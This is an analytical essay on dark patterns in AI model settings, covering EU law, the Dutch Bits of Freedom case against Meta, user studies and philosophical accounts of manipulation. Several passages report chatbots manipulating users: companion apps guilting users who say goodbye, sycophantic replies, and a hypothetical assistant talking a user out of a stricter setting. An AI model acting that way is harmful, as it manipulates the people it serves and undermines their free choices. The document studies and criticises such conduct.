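Article 25 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), one of the best-known legal rules on dark patterns, forbids online platforms to run their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make "free and informed decisions" (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). The claim that a user's choice justifies a setting depends on almost the same conditions, so a design that breached Article 25 would undermine that claim too. Recital 67, an explanatory passage in the law, covers practices that impair choices "either on purpose or in effect", as the German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) noted in a complaint against Meta.

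*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a narrower definition from the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz. They count an interface as a dark pattern if its designers "knowingly confuse users", make it hard for users to say what they really want, or manipulate them into doing particular things. By this definition, a designer who moved the supportive option to the top of a sign-up screen because it looked tidier wouldn't have made a dark pattern, at least until someone noticed the effect and kept the layout anyway. Under Recital 67, the designer's intention wouldn't matter, but the effect on users' decisions would have to be material.

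Much steering meets neither definition. Gray (2023), a researcher on dark patterns, gives the example of automatic enrolment in a pension plan, a nudge that still lets people "go their own way". An ordinary default is similar if users can see it, change it easily and rely on the change lasting. Persuasion gives users reasons they can assess. If the app tells Mara that a stricter style will point out more problems and that some people find this tiring, she can decide whether she minds. It would be different if the claim were false, or if the app repeated it every morning until she gave in. Philosophers disagree about exactly where influence becomes manipulation.

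Defaults are the hardest to classify. DSA Observatory's *Investigation* objected to preselected settings in the onboarding of Facebook and Snapchat because users might agree to them without knowing it. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the American non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, goes further and counts a preselected setting as a dark pattern if it favours the platform over the user and relies on people's tendency to leave it alone. By that standard, a flattering default could be a dark pattern even with a large, clear switch beside it. Article 25 instead concerns the effect on the user's decision, which outsiders can test more easily than whose interests a company had in mind.

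Article 25 may not apply to assistants. It binds providers of online platforms, as DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) explains, and a private conversation with a chatbot is not obviously a platform under the law. It also excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. It is still a useful standard for judging a settings menu.

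### Four ways to undermine a setting

The simplest way to steer users is to hide a setting. Suppose Mara can turn on a friendly style from the chat window but has to go through three menus to find a strict one. She can still choose the strict style, but only if she knows it exists and cares enough to look for it.

A company can also keep asking users to change a setting they have already chosen. If Mara has picked the strict style and a pop-up offers her "a warmer experience" every morning, she has to refuse every day to keep her setting, while accepting once is enough to change it. Article 25 lists repeated requests for a choice the user has already made among the practices on which the European Commission may issue guidelines.

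Resetting the choice wears people down in a similar way. Suppose 1,000 users pick the strict style, the app returns to the friendly one every day, and each day 10% of those still switching back give up for good. After 30 days, only about 42 people (1,000 × 0.9³⁰) would still be switching back. If 1% gave up each day, about 740 would be. The real decline would probably slow down, since the least patient people would give up first. But the company's records could still end up showing nearly everyone on the friendly style, even though none of them had decided they preferred it.

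Finally, a company can make the alternative worse, for example by offering the strict style without voice or memory. In a roughly similar case, Joshi and colleagues report that a researcher lost two years of work by turning off ChatGPT's "data consent" option, which deleted the chat history. The companion app Replika has something closer to a tone control. It rewards people for logging in on consecutive days, and they can spend the rewards on changing their companion's personality. Someone who wants a different personality therefore has a reason to use the current one more.

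### How much these designs change what people choose

Luguri and Strahilevitz measured the effect of dark patterns by offering people a data protection and identity theft plan. The plan wasn't real, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards. The control group could simply accept or decline. The mild design marked acceptance as recommended and put refusal behind a button labelled "Other options". The aggressive design added further screens that people had to get through before they could refuse. Strahilevitz (2022) gave the results in a presentation to California's privacy regulator:

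| Design | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting people who dropped out as refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% |

Everyone considered the same plan, so the designs alone explain why acceptance more than doubled with the mild version and nearly quadrupled with the aggressive one. The two figures for the aggressive design imply that roughly one person in eight left before finishing. Shi and colleagues report that the aggressive design also provoked a backlash and distrust. They add that people often failed to notice the mild design, and that it worked better on people with less education.

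A company that cares about its reputation may therefore do better with the mild design. It also looks most like an ordinary settings menu, where a "recommended" tag and a "more options" link would not seem unusual. But the participants were deciding about an unfamiliar product they had not asked for, and Mara may have firmer views about how she wants an assistant to talk to her.

Cookie banners are a better comparison in one respect, because people choose a lasting setting while trying to do something else. In 2019, researchers checked 680 popular websites in the UK that used one of five common banner systems. Half had no button for rejecting all tracking, and only 12.6% made rejecting it as easy as accepting it. The researchers then used a browser extension to show their own banners to 40 people in the United States as they browsed normally. Taking the "reject all" button off the first page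 raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The option was still available further in, but 93% of interactions never went beyond the first page.

After the experiment, the researchers showed participants a record of their answers. Many said the answers didn't match the privacy settings they would ideally want, and the reason they gave most often was the banners' design. The sample was small and mostly young people with university degrees, whom the researchers expected to cope with such banners better than average.

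In a separate experiment, hiding the button had a smaller effect. It made people 17.1% less likely to reject cookies on websites they visited for a survey, and 9.4% less likely during their own browsing. Placing "accept all" first raised acceptance by 2% to 3.3%, and greying out the other options raised it by less than 2%. If settings menus are similar, putting the strict style on a second page would matter much more than its position or colour on the first.

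People probably care more about an assistant they talk to every day than about cookies, so they may be more willing to look for a tone control. But a cookie banner shows people the choice automatically, while they see the options in a personality menu only if they open it.

### A feed choice that reset itself

The closest legal case to a steered autonomy setting concerns the order of posts on Facebook and Instagram. Under the DSA, very large platforms must offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning predictions about a user from their data and behaviour. Any control for choosing between feeds must be direct and easy to reach. Meta offered such a feed, but according to Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, it hid the feed behind a logo and removed direct access to features such as private messages for people who chose it. The app also returned to the profiled feed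 each time they opened it.

So the group was complaining that a single control combined hiding, resetting and making the alternative worse. It also argued that Meta had a motive, since the profiled feed lets the company show more ads based on people's interests and behaviour. That is the claimant's account of Meta's reasons, but an assistant company would have a similar incentive if a flattering setting brought users back more often.

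In April 2025, Bits of Freedom and other European organisations complained to the Irish regulator responsible for Meta. Bits of Freedom also asked Meta directly to respect users' choices. When talks failed, it sued Meta in Amsterdam that September. It used a fast procedure because the Netherlands was to hold elections at the end of October.

The District Court of Amsterdam ruled for the group on 2 October 2025. According to Golunova's (2025) legal summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court found that making people choose the feed again whenever they reopened the app caused choice fatigue and infringed their autonomy. It held that this was a dark pattern under Article 25. It also found that Meta had made the option too hard to reach in several parts of the two apps.

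In passages quoted in Fabbri's *Ineffective by design*, the court noted that choosing the feed without profiling "requires an active action on the part of the user". It did not find it plausible that someone who then moved to another section of the app had deliberately decided to undo that choice. By the same reasoning, if Mara has asked for a strict assistant, she doesn't choose a friendly one just by starting a new conversation.

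The court gave Meta two weeks to make users' choices last when they changed sections or reopened the app. If it failed, it would have to pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The order covered only users in the Netherlands.

Meta had argued that any measures should end after the elections and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. The elections would have been over long before then, and Fabbri reads the two arguments together as a sign that Meta did not intend to comply at all. Meta then asked for more time, until 31 January 2026. According to EDRi's *Judge grants Meta limited postponement in Bits of Freedom lawsuit*, a judge gave it until 31 December, partly so that it could make lasting changes.

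In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (Amsterdam Court of Appeal, 2026), Meta said it had introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the earlier ruling. That was half the shortest time it had said it would need. Around 4% of users still had the old interface until at least mid-March, and Meta blamed bugs and other technical problems.

The appeal didn't test the court's reasoning about choice fatigue. Meta withdrew all its objections on the substance one working day before the hearing, according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026), an article written by the group itself. The remaining dispute was mainly over whether the case had been urgent and the deadline too short. On 10 March 2026 the appeal court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, because it considered the earlier limit too weak an incentive to comply.

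Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) reported that Meta was confident it complied with the DSA and planned to challenge the ruling in full proceedings. In May, Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had gone to the Dutch Supreme Court for cassation, in which the court reviews whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but does not re-examine the facts. The Supreme Court had not ruled when Fabbri wrote about the case, after the beginning of July. Its decision may influence other countries, but the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the DSA means, as the Dutch government told parliament in an answer published by Officiële Bekendmakingen.

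The finding on choice fatigue therefore rests on one court's decision in a fast procedure, but its basic idea isn't specific to social media. A company that relies on the fact that a user chose a setting should keep that setting until the user changes it. ChatGPT's personalities already meet this condition, since a selected personality applies to every chat. The case is less clear for the users whom OpenAI moved to the default when it withdrew the Nerdy preset. OpenAI could no longer give them what they had picked, but they still ended up on a setting they hadn't chosen.

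The ruling also does little for people who never make a choice, because Meta can still show the profiled feed to anyone who doesn't ask for the other one. Fabbri ends by asking whether users will use the control they have gained. The search-engine experiment gives reason to doubt that most will, since many people in it stayed with a default that researchers had switched.

In July 2026, the European Commission published preliminary findings that Meta had not adequately assessed how addictive features of Facebook and Instagram, such as highly personalised recommendations, affect users' physical and mental health. The Commission argued that these features can shift the brain into "autopilot mode". The findings concern how people use a feed rather than how they choose one, but someone scrolling on autopilot is unlikely to look for a different feed.

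### Defaults and controls in chatbots

Joshi and colleagues examined how dark patterns might appear in general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and in companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI. They gathered patterns that earlier researchers had described in other technologies and selected 37 that could apply to chatbots. They illustrated some with news reports, screenshots and their own test conversations.

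Joshi and colleagues' examples of bad defaults concern data rather than tone. ChatGPT saves conversations unless the user deletes them or opens a temporary chat, and chatbot companies often train their models on conversations unless the user opts out. Joshi and colleagues say that companies often hide the relevant setting, so some users probably don't know it exists. These examples show that chatbots can have consequential settings that many users never look at, but they don't show that companies treat tone controls the same way.

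During long sessions, ChatGPT may suggest taking a break. The pop-up has a large black button marked "Keep chatting" and, in small plain text, the option "This was helpful". Joshi and colleagues object that this design makes continuing the obvious choice and doesn't make clear that the other option is the way out. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* adds that users can't say the reminder wasn't helpful. These criticisms are fair, but a reminder with a badly designed exit may still be better than no reminder.

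Joshi and colleagues warn that repeating their tests might give different results, because a chatbot's replies can vary between sessions and over time. They therefore present their examples as "indicative demonstrations of how a pattern can manifest". Luria was less cautious when she told 404 Media that dark patterns "aren't just common" but affect how people use all the major chatbots. The examples come from several large companies, but they don't show how often an ordinary user encounters a dark pattern.

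The same report lists sycophancy as a dark pattern, which would make a flattering default a dark pattern however clear the settings menu was. When the question is whether a choice counts, it seems more useful to treat sycophancy separately from dark patterns, because someone could fully understand what a low-challenge setting does and still want it. Joshi and colleagues partly allow for this. They accept that users may welcome some of the patterns with the right safeguards, and they recommend that companies let people customise an assistant's emotional style, with examples of what each choice would mean. They object most firmly to designs such as those that play on users' emotions.

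### When the assistant argues for a setting

An assistant could also steer users in conversation. Suppose Mara's assistant is on a friendly setting and she asks it to switch to a strict one. It replies, "Of course, but you've been so open with me lately, and most people find the strict style quite cold. Why don't we leave it for tonight?" Mara agrees. No major assistant is known to do this, although ChatGPT does offer to update tone preferences during conversations.

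The reply makes a claim about other users that Mara can't check, and it suggests that wanting criticism would spoil something between her and the assistant. It does this without hiding the control or refusing to change it. The reply also comes from the friendly version, which she wanted to replace because she no longer trusted its encouragement. An assistant could instead describe how the strict style differs, show her a sample and switch if she still wanted it.

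Shi and colleagues call this kind of influence "LLM dark patterns" (LLM stands for large language model, the technology behind these assistants). They define these as manipulative or deceptive ways of interacting that steer people toward beliefs, decisions or behaviour they might not otherwise adopt. Their definition doesn't require anyone to have intended the effect. Training can produce unplanned flattery, as it seems to have done with the GPT-4o update, so an assistant might defend the friendly setting even if the company never instructed it to.

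The closest evidence that a chatbot's words can keep people from leaving comes from companion apps. De Freitas and colleagues, as summarised by Joshi and colleagues, studied what happens when users say goodbye. In 37% of these conversations, chatbots on apps such as Replika and Character.AI used guilt or the fear of missing out to try to keep the user. In 21% of the responses, the chatbot implied that the user was neglecting it. At their most effective, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by 14 times.

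Changing a setting resembles saying goodbye in that the user has decided to do something that may reduce their use of the product, and a reply can delay it. But people often go to a companion app for a relationship and may feel guilty about leaving, while few would feel guilty about changing the tone of a work assistant. It is also easier to measure whether someone sends another message after saying goodbye than whether they would have been happier with a stricter setting.

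Companies can use emotional wording on buttons too. 404 Media described a companion app called Cute AI that shows people a plea not to leave and two options, "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". An app could label a stricter setting in a similar way, though most users would probably see through wording that crude.

### Whether people notice, and whether noticing helps

Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about dark patterns in chatbot replies. Nearly all of them used chatbots at least several times a week. In each of eleven scenarios, based partly on 482 reported incidents involving chatbots, participants compared a reply containing a dark pattern with a neutral one. They discussed which they preferred and whether either seemed manipulative.

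Participants readily objected to invasions of privacy, apparent commercial bias and chatbots that posed as experts. They were more likely to miss politeness, flattery and long-windedness, or to regard them as normal chatbot behaviour, especially when they were focused on a task or doubted their own judgement. Most resisted the tactics they considered deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred some of them because they were comforting, convenient or entertaining. Some participants blamed the company, some the model and some the user.

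The sample was young and small, so we can't conclude much from it about users in general. The interviews may also have made the patterns easier to notice than in daily life. The researchers asked participants about manipulation and showed them a neutral reply beside each dark pattern, whereas Mara would see only the friendly assistant's reply.

If people often miss such influence, a timely warning might help them. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a browser tool in which an animated dog monitors a conversation for five kinds of dark pattern, including sycophancy and favouring particular brands. A separate model detects the patterns, so the tool doesn't rely on the chatbot to report on itself.

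The researchers randomly assigned 150 people to five groups. One group had no help from the tool. Two groups learned about dark patterns before they began, and two received warnings as the patterns appeared. In one group of each pair, people also had to write a response before continuing, which the researchers hoped would make them think. Everyone planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use dark patterns at certain points.

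Without help, people followed 71.7% of the recommendations that contained dark patterns. Those who received simple warnings during the conversation followed 53.7%. Those who also had to write a response followed 63.0%, which wasn't significantly different from either of the other figures. Teaching people about dark patterns in advance didn't significantly reduce compliance. A brief warning at the right time seems to have been at least as useful as a more demanding one, although there were only about 30 people in each group.

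The warnings didn't make people noticeably better at identifying dark patterns. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged one that contained a dark pattern, and people in the different groups reported similar levels of awareness afterwards. Even when people do notice a dark pattern, that may not be enough to protect them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had recognised that an assistant was steering their shopping still often chose the product it promoted. In another, "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly reduce the effect of promoted recommendations.

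These experiments concerned trips, presentations and purchases, not settings. Participants may also have followed some recommendations because they were good, so the 71.7% doesn't measure how many people were misled. The results for sycophancy are the most relevant to Mara's situation. Participants flagged only 4.0% of the sycophantic messages, compared with 14.0% of those in which the chatbot implied human feelings or experiences. Yet they followed 77.0% of the recommendations that came with sycophancy, the highest rate for any of the five patterns.

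## When steering a user toward a setting is manipulation

A company accused of manipulating its users into a flattering setting can say that it told no lies, that people could pick any setting, and that nobody meant to push them toward flattery. Whether these defences work depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports no consensus even on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. Four accounts of manipulation bear on the company's defences, because they differ over whether it matters if the company hid something, what it intended, or whether it cared how its design worked.

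### Four accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions, usually by exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. Persuasion is open because it gives people reasons or incentives they can weigh. Coercion is open too. If Mara's manager threatens to fire her unless she works on Saturdays, she has only one acceptable option, but she knows why she is taking it. Someone who has been manipulated doesn't fully understand why she acted as she did. On this account, a nudge is manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness.

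In one of their examples, you love martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who put martinis in front of you are tempting you, but you can see what they are doing. Other friends want you to stay sober, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know you will see them. Susser and colleagues say these friends have manipulated you, even though you agree that you shouldn't drink, because they hid their plan.

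People never see everything that influences them, so this account has to specify what counts as hidden. Susser and colleagues say that people need only a roughly correct idea of why an influence is there and how it works. Smokers understand why a cigarette packet carries a frightening picture. They would be wrong about the reason if the alcohol industry had secretly paid officials to put it there so that smokers would drink instead. Similarly, Mara doesn't need to know the psychology of defaults, but if she assumes that a company chose its default because it suits most people, that should be roughly true.

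Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulation by the influencer's intent. He pictures belief, desire and emotion as levers, each with an ideal position. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should follow what a person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person's levers away from these ideals, as the influencer understands them. Noggle compares this to lying, since a person who says something she believes is false has lied even if it turns out to be true.

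The same words can therefore be manipulative or not, depending on the speaker's intent. Suppose a colleague describes a failed bakery to Mara in painful detail. If he thinks she is too relaxed about the risks of opening her own, he is offering what Noggle calls "non-rational counselling". If he secretly expects her bakery to do well and just wants her to stay, he is manipulating her, even if she can tell what he is doing, because Noggle counts open temptation as manipulation. Noggle doesn't count narrowing someone's options, which he calls "maneuvering". He compares it to herding cattle, and manipulation to riding a horse. He wrote before the debate about nudges, but his definition would make a nudge counselling if it sincerely aimed to improve someone's judgement.

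In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) calls an attempt to influence someone manipulative to the extent that it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to their capacity for reflection and deliberation". Persuasion isn't manipulative, because it presents facts and reasons fairly. Manipulation takes away some of a person's agency, and coercion lies at the far end of the same scale. He thinks most nudges, such as reminders and warnings, aren't manipulative, but he treats redesigning a website to draw customers to the most expensive products as a borderline case.

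A lot depends on how much reflection counts as "sufficiently" engaging someone's judgment. In his reply, *Manipulating System 2 and the Illusion of Caveat Emptor*, van Osselaer pointed out that almost anything a marketer does, including the order in which information appears, affects choices in ways people often don't notice. If a lack of reflection is enough for manipulation, he argued, "you can't not manipulate". Sunstein can answer that some choices need little reflection, but then someone has to decide how much each choice needs. Picking an assistant's tone needs hardly any for questions about sourdough but more if Mara will consult it about leaving her job, and the same menu covers both.

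Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, defines manipulation as careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if they meet two conditions:

1. They aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by some method.
2. They disregard whether the method reveals to that person any reasons she has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A manipulator would use a method even if it showed the person no reasons. Persuasion differs because the persuader chooses a method that reveals reasons. Coercion may be a kind of manipulation with force added. Even a nudge from someone who cares about the person can be manipulative if they chose it only because it works.

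Klenk developed this account partly because he thinks manipulation can be open. In an example he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father tells his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. His guilt trip is obvious, and she cancels anyway. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, a victim could stop it from being manipulation just by noticing it, even though the manipulator had done the same thing. Susser and colleagues reject examples like this. If the daughter can see the pressure and resist it, they would say, she has simply acted on bad reasons, and if she can't resist it, her father has coerced her.

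### Influence that nobody can avoid

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea of nudges, argue that some choice architecture is unavoidable. Sunstein writes, "Life cannot be navigated without default rules". A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, and people will take more of whatever it is. Similarly, an assistant has to start on some setting, and a list of personalities has to begin with one of them.

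This refutes the complaint that a company shouldn't influence its users' settings at all. But deliberately choosing one arrangement over another can still be manipulative. Some people deny this because there had to be some arrangement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers them with an example. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Jones couldn't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse making his rival late on purpose.

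A company has to set some default, but it can do so without counting on tired people to leave it unchanged. Many other designs are avoidable, such as putting an option three menus deep or asking Mara every morning whether she would like a warmer experience.

### Five cases

The accounts are easiest to compare on particular designs:

- **Habit.** A company's assistant has always been agreeable. When the company adds a settings menu, it makes that style the default without considering the others.
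- **A/B test.** The company tries two sign-up flows and keeps the one that brings more people back. The winner lists the supportive option first. Nobody intended to promote flattery or has asked why that flow won.
- **Disclosure.** The first screen explains that the warm style is on, that it tends to agree with users, and that the company made it the default because people who use it return more often, which is good for business. A button on the same screen changes it.
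- **Hidden option.** The company finds that people on the critical style use the assistant less, so it moves that option to a third menu where few will look.
- **Nudge toward challenge.** The company believes most people make better decisions with a critical assistant. It preselects that style during sign-up without explaining why, expecting many people to leave it on.

None of the four texts discusses settings like these, so the verdicts below come from applying their definitions, and some are debatable.

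| Case | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Sunstein | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | No | No | No | No |
| A/B test | No, though perhaps a "manipulative practice" | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Disclosure | No | Only if the company thinks users should switch | No | Yes |
| Hidden option | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nudge toward challenge | Probably | No, if sincere | Probably not | Yes |

On all four accounts, the company that kept its default out of habit did not manipulate its users. It was careless in the ordinary sense, but Klenk's definition also requires an aim, and this company wasn't trying to get anyone to do anything. Its users could still be on a bad setting, and the company may have neglected them by never thinking about its default.

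The accounts also agree that hiding the critical option is manipulative. Mara doesn't know that the company is steering her, and she can't reflect on an option she hasn't seen. Noggle counts deliberately leaving out relevant information as manipulation, as when a charity doesn't mention that most donations pay for overheads. If the company had instead withdrawn the critical style and announced it, users who wanted criticism might well have been angrier, but neither Susser and colleagues nor Noggle would call it manipulation, because it would have changed what users could choose without interfering with how they chose.

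The accounts disagree about the disclosed default because they disagree about what honesty achieves. For Susser and colleagues, it removes what made the influence manipulative. Sunstein doesn't think disclosure always helps, since a cinema that announced subliminal advertisements would still be manipulating its audience. But he thinks a default isn't manipulative as long as whoever sets it hides nothing, and he is somewhat reassured by evidence that people reject defaults they really dislike when opting out is easy. The wording of the notice could change his verdict. He criticises banks that pushed customers toward costly overdraft services with lines such as "Don't lose your ATM and Debit Card Overdraft Protection". A notice that warned Mara not to lose her warm assistant would use the same trick.

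On Noggle's account, whether the default is manipulative depends on what the company thinks of it. A company can make money from a setting without leading users astray. But if it believes many users should switch, and counts on them to realize this and never get round to it, it is exploiting the gap between what they want and what they think best. Klenk would still call the default manipulative, because the company chose it to bring users back and would have chosen it whether or not it helped them see any reason to want a warm assistant. The notice gives users useful information, but it doesn't change why the company chose the default.

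A "yes" under Klenk's definition is a milder criticism than a "yes" under Noggle's, though. Noggle set out to explain why all manipulative action is blameworthy. Klenk thinks manipulation is often permissible, as when parents get small children to do things without explaining why, and he accepts that much ordinary selling fits his definition. Sunstein (2016), in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, recommends separating three questions: what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might be justified anyway. The table covers only the first.

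### The sign-up flow that nobody planned

The A/B-tested flow matters most in practice because a company could steer people toward flattery this way without anyone deciding to, as the invented sign-up test showed. Mara sees the same screen and taps the same button whether a designer meant to steer her or a test selected the flow.

Three of the accounts require intent, but of slightly different kinds. Susser and colleagues require someone to intend the influence to be hidden. Noggle requires someone to be trying to lead the user astray. Sunstein requires an intentional manipulator, and otherwise looks at how well the influence engages people's judgement. The team running the test doesn't seem to meet any of these requirements, since it wasn't trying to influence which setting people chose.

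But the team did want to influence whether people came back. If returning is the behaviour in question, Klenk's first condition is met. The second is met too, because the team would have kept the winning flow regardless of what the flow revealed to users. Klenk gives a similar example about the meditation app Headspace. Its reminders would be manipulative if the company had chosen them to increase engagement "no matter what", but not if it had chosen them to show people reasons to meditate. On this reading, the company is manipulating Mara into returning, and her setting is only the means.

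The same move weakens Sunstein's verdict. The team intended to change what people do, and it picked a design without caring whether they thought about it. Sunstein could reply that deciding to open an app again doesn't call for much reflection. That seems right for a single visit, but less so for a setting that affects every conversation.

Another way to criticise the company is to say that it engages in what Susser and colleagues call a "manipulative practice", a strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A company that repeatedly tests sign-up screens and keeps those that bring the most users back should perhaps expect some of them to work by exploiting haste or inertia. But it isn't clear how far this helps. Susser and colleagues introduced the idea because it is hard to prove what effect an influence had on its targets, and they still hold that manipulation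 itself requires intent. If nobody intends to hide anything, a reasonable person might expect users to choose badly without expecting manipulation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a very similar case, an algorithm that tries out versions of an interface and keeps whichever ones increase engagement. One response is to drop the requirement that manipulation involve intent, and another is to keep it and deny that the algorithm manipulates anyone. Some philosophers say that technology can manipulate in a looser sense, or that its influence is only "manipulation-like". One can also ask whether the people who built the system took enough care to keep it from influencing users in manipulative ways.

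For settings menus, the most useful approach seems to be to consider how careful the builders were. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that manipulation can consist of wanting someone to do something and being reckless about how one gets them to do it. This distinguishes between companies that the other approaches would group together. A company that tests fifty screens, keeps whichever brings back the most people and never checks what they chose has been reckless, while a small team that runs one test on two sensible layouts hardly has. Since OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o update in 2025, other companies have also had less excuse for being surprised when a test favours flattery.

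### Keeping a design after learning why it works

Suppose that three months after launch, an analyst works out why the sign-up flow won. It put more people on the supportive setting, and most of the extra people had tapped the first option without reading the others. The manager responsible reads the analysis and leaves the flow unchanged.

The manager is relying on people not reading, because the sign-up flow brings them back through hurried choices and might lose its advantage if everyone read all the options. If someone knowingly relies on something to achieve her goal, we would normally say she intends it. The manager might say that her aim is still to get more people to return, as it was before she read the analysis, and that the hurried choices are a side effect she knows about, much as a dentist knows that a filling will hurt. But the dentist would gladly do without the pain, and the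 filling would work just as well without it.

Her reason for keeping the flow also matters. If an engineer offers to randomise the order of the options and she refuses because fewer people would come back, her intention is fairly clear. It is less clear if she agrees but the engineers are too busy to make the change until spring.

Once the manager relies on users' hurried choices, it is much harder to clear the company of manipulation under the three accounts that cleared it before. She knows that people are overlooking relevant information and wants this to continue, which is close to what Noggle means by trying to make someone fall short of an ideal. Susser and colleagues could point out that users take the screen for an ordinary list, and that she now has a reason not to correct them. She is also the intentional manipulator that Sunstein's account requires and that was missing before.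 For Klenk, the flow was manipulative from the start, although he could agree that the manager is more to blame now.

The analyst's finding matters because if people had read every description and still preferred the supportive style, the manager could keep the flow with a clear conscience. She would know that the flow led more people to choose that style, but she wouldn't be relying on a mistake.

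If manipulation requires intent, a company could avoid manipulating people by making sure that nobody asks why its tests come out as they do. In a large company this might take no effort, since the analyst who understands the result and the manager who approves the design may never speak. Baron's point about recklessness solves this problem, because deliberately not looking is a way of being reckless.

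OpenAI's release of HH, the flattering GPT-4o update, was a real case of partial knowledge, although it involved a model rather than a setting. If the Model Behavior team's worries about HH reached the people who decided to release it, it would be fairer to call them reckless than ignorant, but there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted to mislead users.

### Whether steering toward challenge is any different

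A design shouldn't count as manipulative just because it leads to flattery, or as acceptable because it leads to criticism. One way to check a test for this bias is to swap the options. If the company buried the supportive style because it thought people should toughen up, Susser and colleagues, Sunstein and Klenk would have the same objections as they do to burying the critical one. The sign-up question about whether an assistant should tell you "what you want to hear" is loaded in favour of the critical style, and so was the name Real Talk.

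In the fifth case, the company preselects a critical assistant for people's own good. Susser and colleagues would probably call this manipulative, since the company uses people's inertia for a purpose it hasn't told them about. The friends who posted articles about calories had good intentions too. Klenk would agree that it is manipulative, because a preselected option doesn't show Mara why criticism might help her. Sunstein would probably allow it because the default is visible and easy to change. He wouldn't excuse it for its benefits, though, since he accepts that manipulation can leave people better off.

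On Noggle's account, a company that sincerely believes it is improving people's judgement is counselling them rather than manipulating them. The same is true of a company that sincerely thinks encouragement is best for anxious people, so the account doesn't favour challenge as such. It favours whatever a company can persuade itself is good for its users, and persuading itself is easier when the setting also makes money. A company that fully believed return visits prove an assistant useful could move millions of people onto a flattering setting without manipulating anyone in Noggle's sense. He would reply that sincere people can still do wrong, and that we can criticise them for holding a belief they should have questioned.

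The philosopher Massimo Renzo, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks good intentions don't remove the problem with manipulation. If I manipulate you into achieving something you want, I am still imposing my end on you, because I haven't left you free to choose whether and how to pursue it. The objection seems even stronger when a company has to guess what people want. Mara may already get all the criticism she needs from her manager, and a company that preselects more of it for her can't know that.

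A critical assistant will question Mara's decisions, perhaps including her decision to keep it. That would make a bad setting easier to escape, so nudging her toward one may do less harm, though the nudge is no more open. It might still be justified, since Sunstein finds mild manipulation acceptable on welfare grounds when the person doing it is well-meaning and well-informed. But companies aren't yet well-informed about this. The three-week study found only modest harms from a sycophantic assistant, and nobody has shown that most people would do better with a critical one.

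The case would be different if Mara had consented to being steered. Sunstein imagines an alcoholic who asks his wife to use any technique, including manipulation, to help him stop drinking. Mara could likewise ask her assistant to make it hard for her to go back to the flattering style. If she hasn't asked, the company can still show her how each style would answer her question about the bakery, including what the friendlier answer leaves out, and let her pick. That wouldn't be manipulation under any of the four accounts, even if the company hoped she would choose the critical style.

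## Whether a steered choice can still justify the setting

Whether a company manipulated its users is one question, and whether their choices justify their settings is another. A team that keeps a sign-up flow because it brings people back may have meant no harm, but if Mara tapped the first button without reading the others, her tap is poor evidence of what she wanted. Equally, a designer may try to trick her and fail because she had already made up her mind. The case against relying on a steered choice therefore has to be about the choice itself. The corruption argument makes that case in four steps:

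1. A selection justifies a setting to a user only if it expresses the user's own judgement.
2. A selection that a company produces by steering the user in its own interest doesn't express the user's judgement.
3. Sign-up screens and settings menus steer users in this way.
4. So the selections users make there don't justify their settings.

Justifying a setting to Mara means having an answer if she complains. Suppose she complains that her assistant praised a bakery budget with an obvious flaw, and the company replies that she picked the supportive style. If the corruption argument is sound, that reply doesn't justify the setting. The company might still have other answers, such as that the style has been good for her on the whole. The argument also doesn't imply that the company should have given her a stricter assistant.

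The argument works only if "steering" means the same thing in its second and third steps. If steering means any influence at all, the third step is obviously true, since every menu has an order, but the second is false, because an accurate description influences people by informing them. If steering means only influence that replaces the user's judgement, the second step is true almost by definition, but the third needs evidence.

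### Whether having the option is enough

A company could reject the first premise by saying that it owed Mara a menu of settings, and that how she used it was up to her. Walker (2020) makes a related point about patients in *Value of choice*, arguing that theories focused on the act of choosing miss the importance of having the opportunity to choose.

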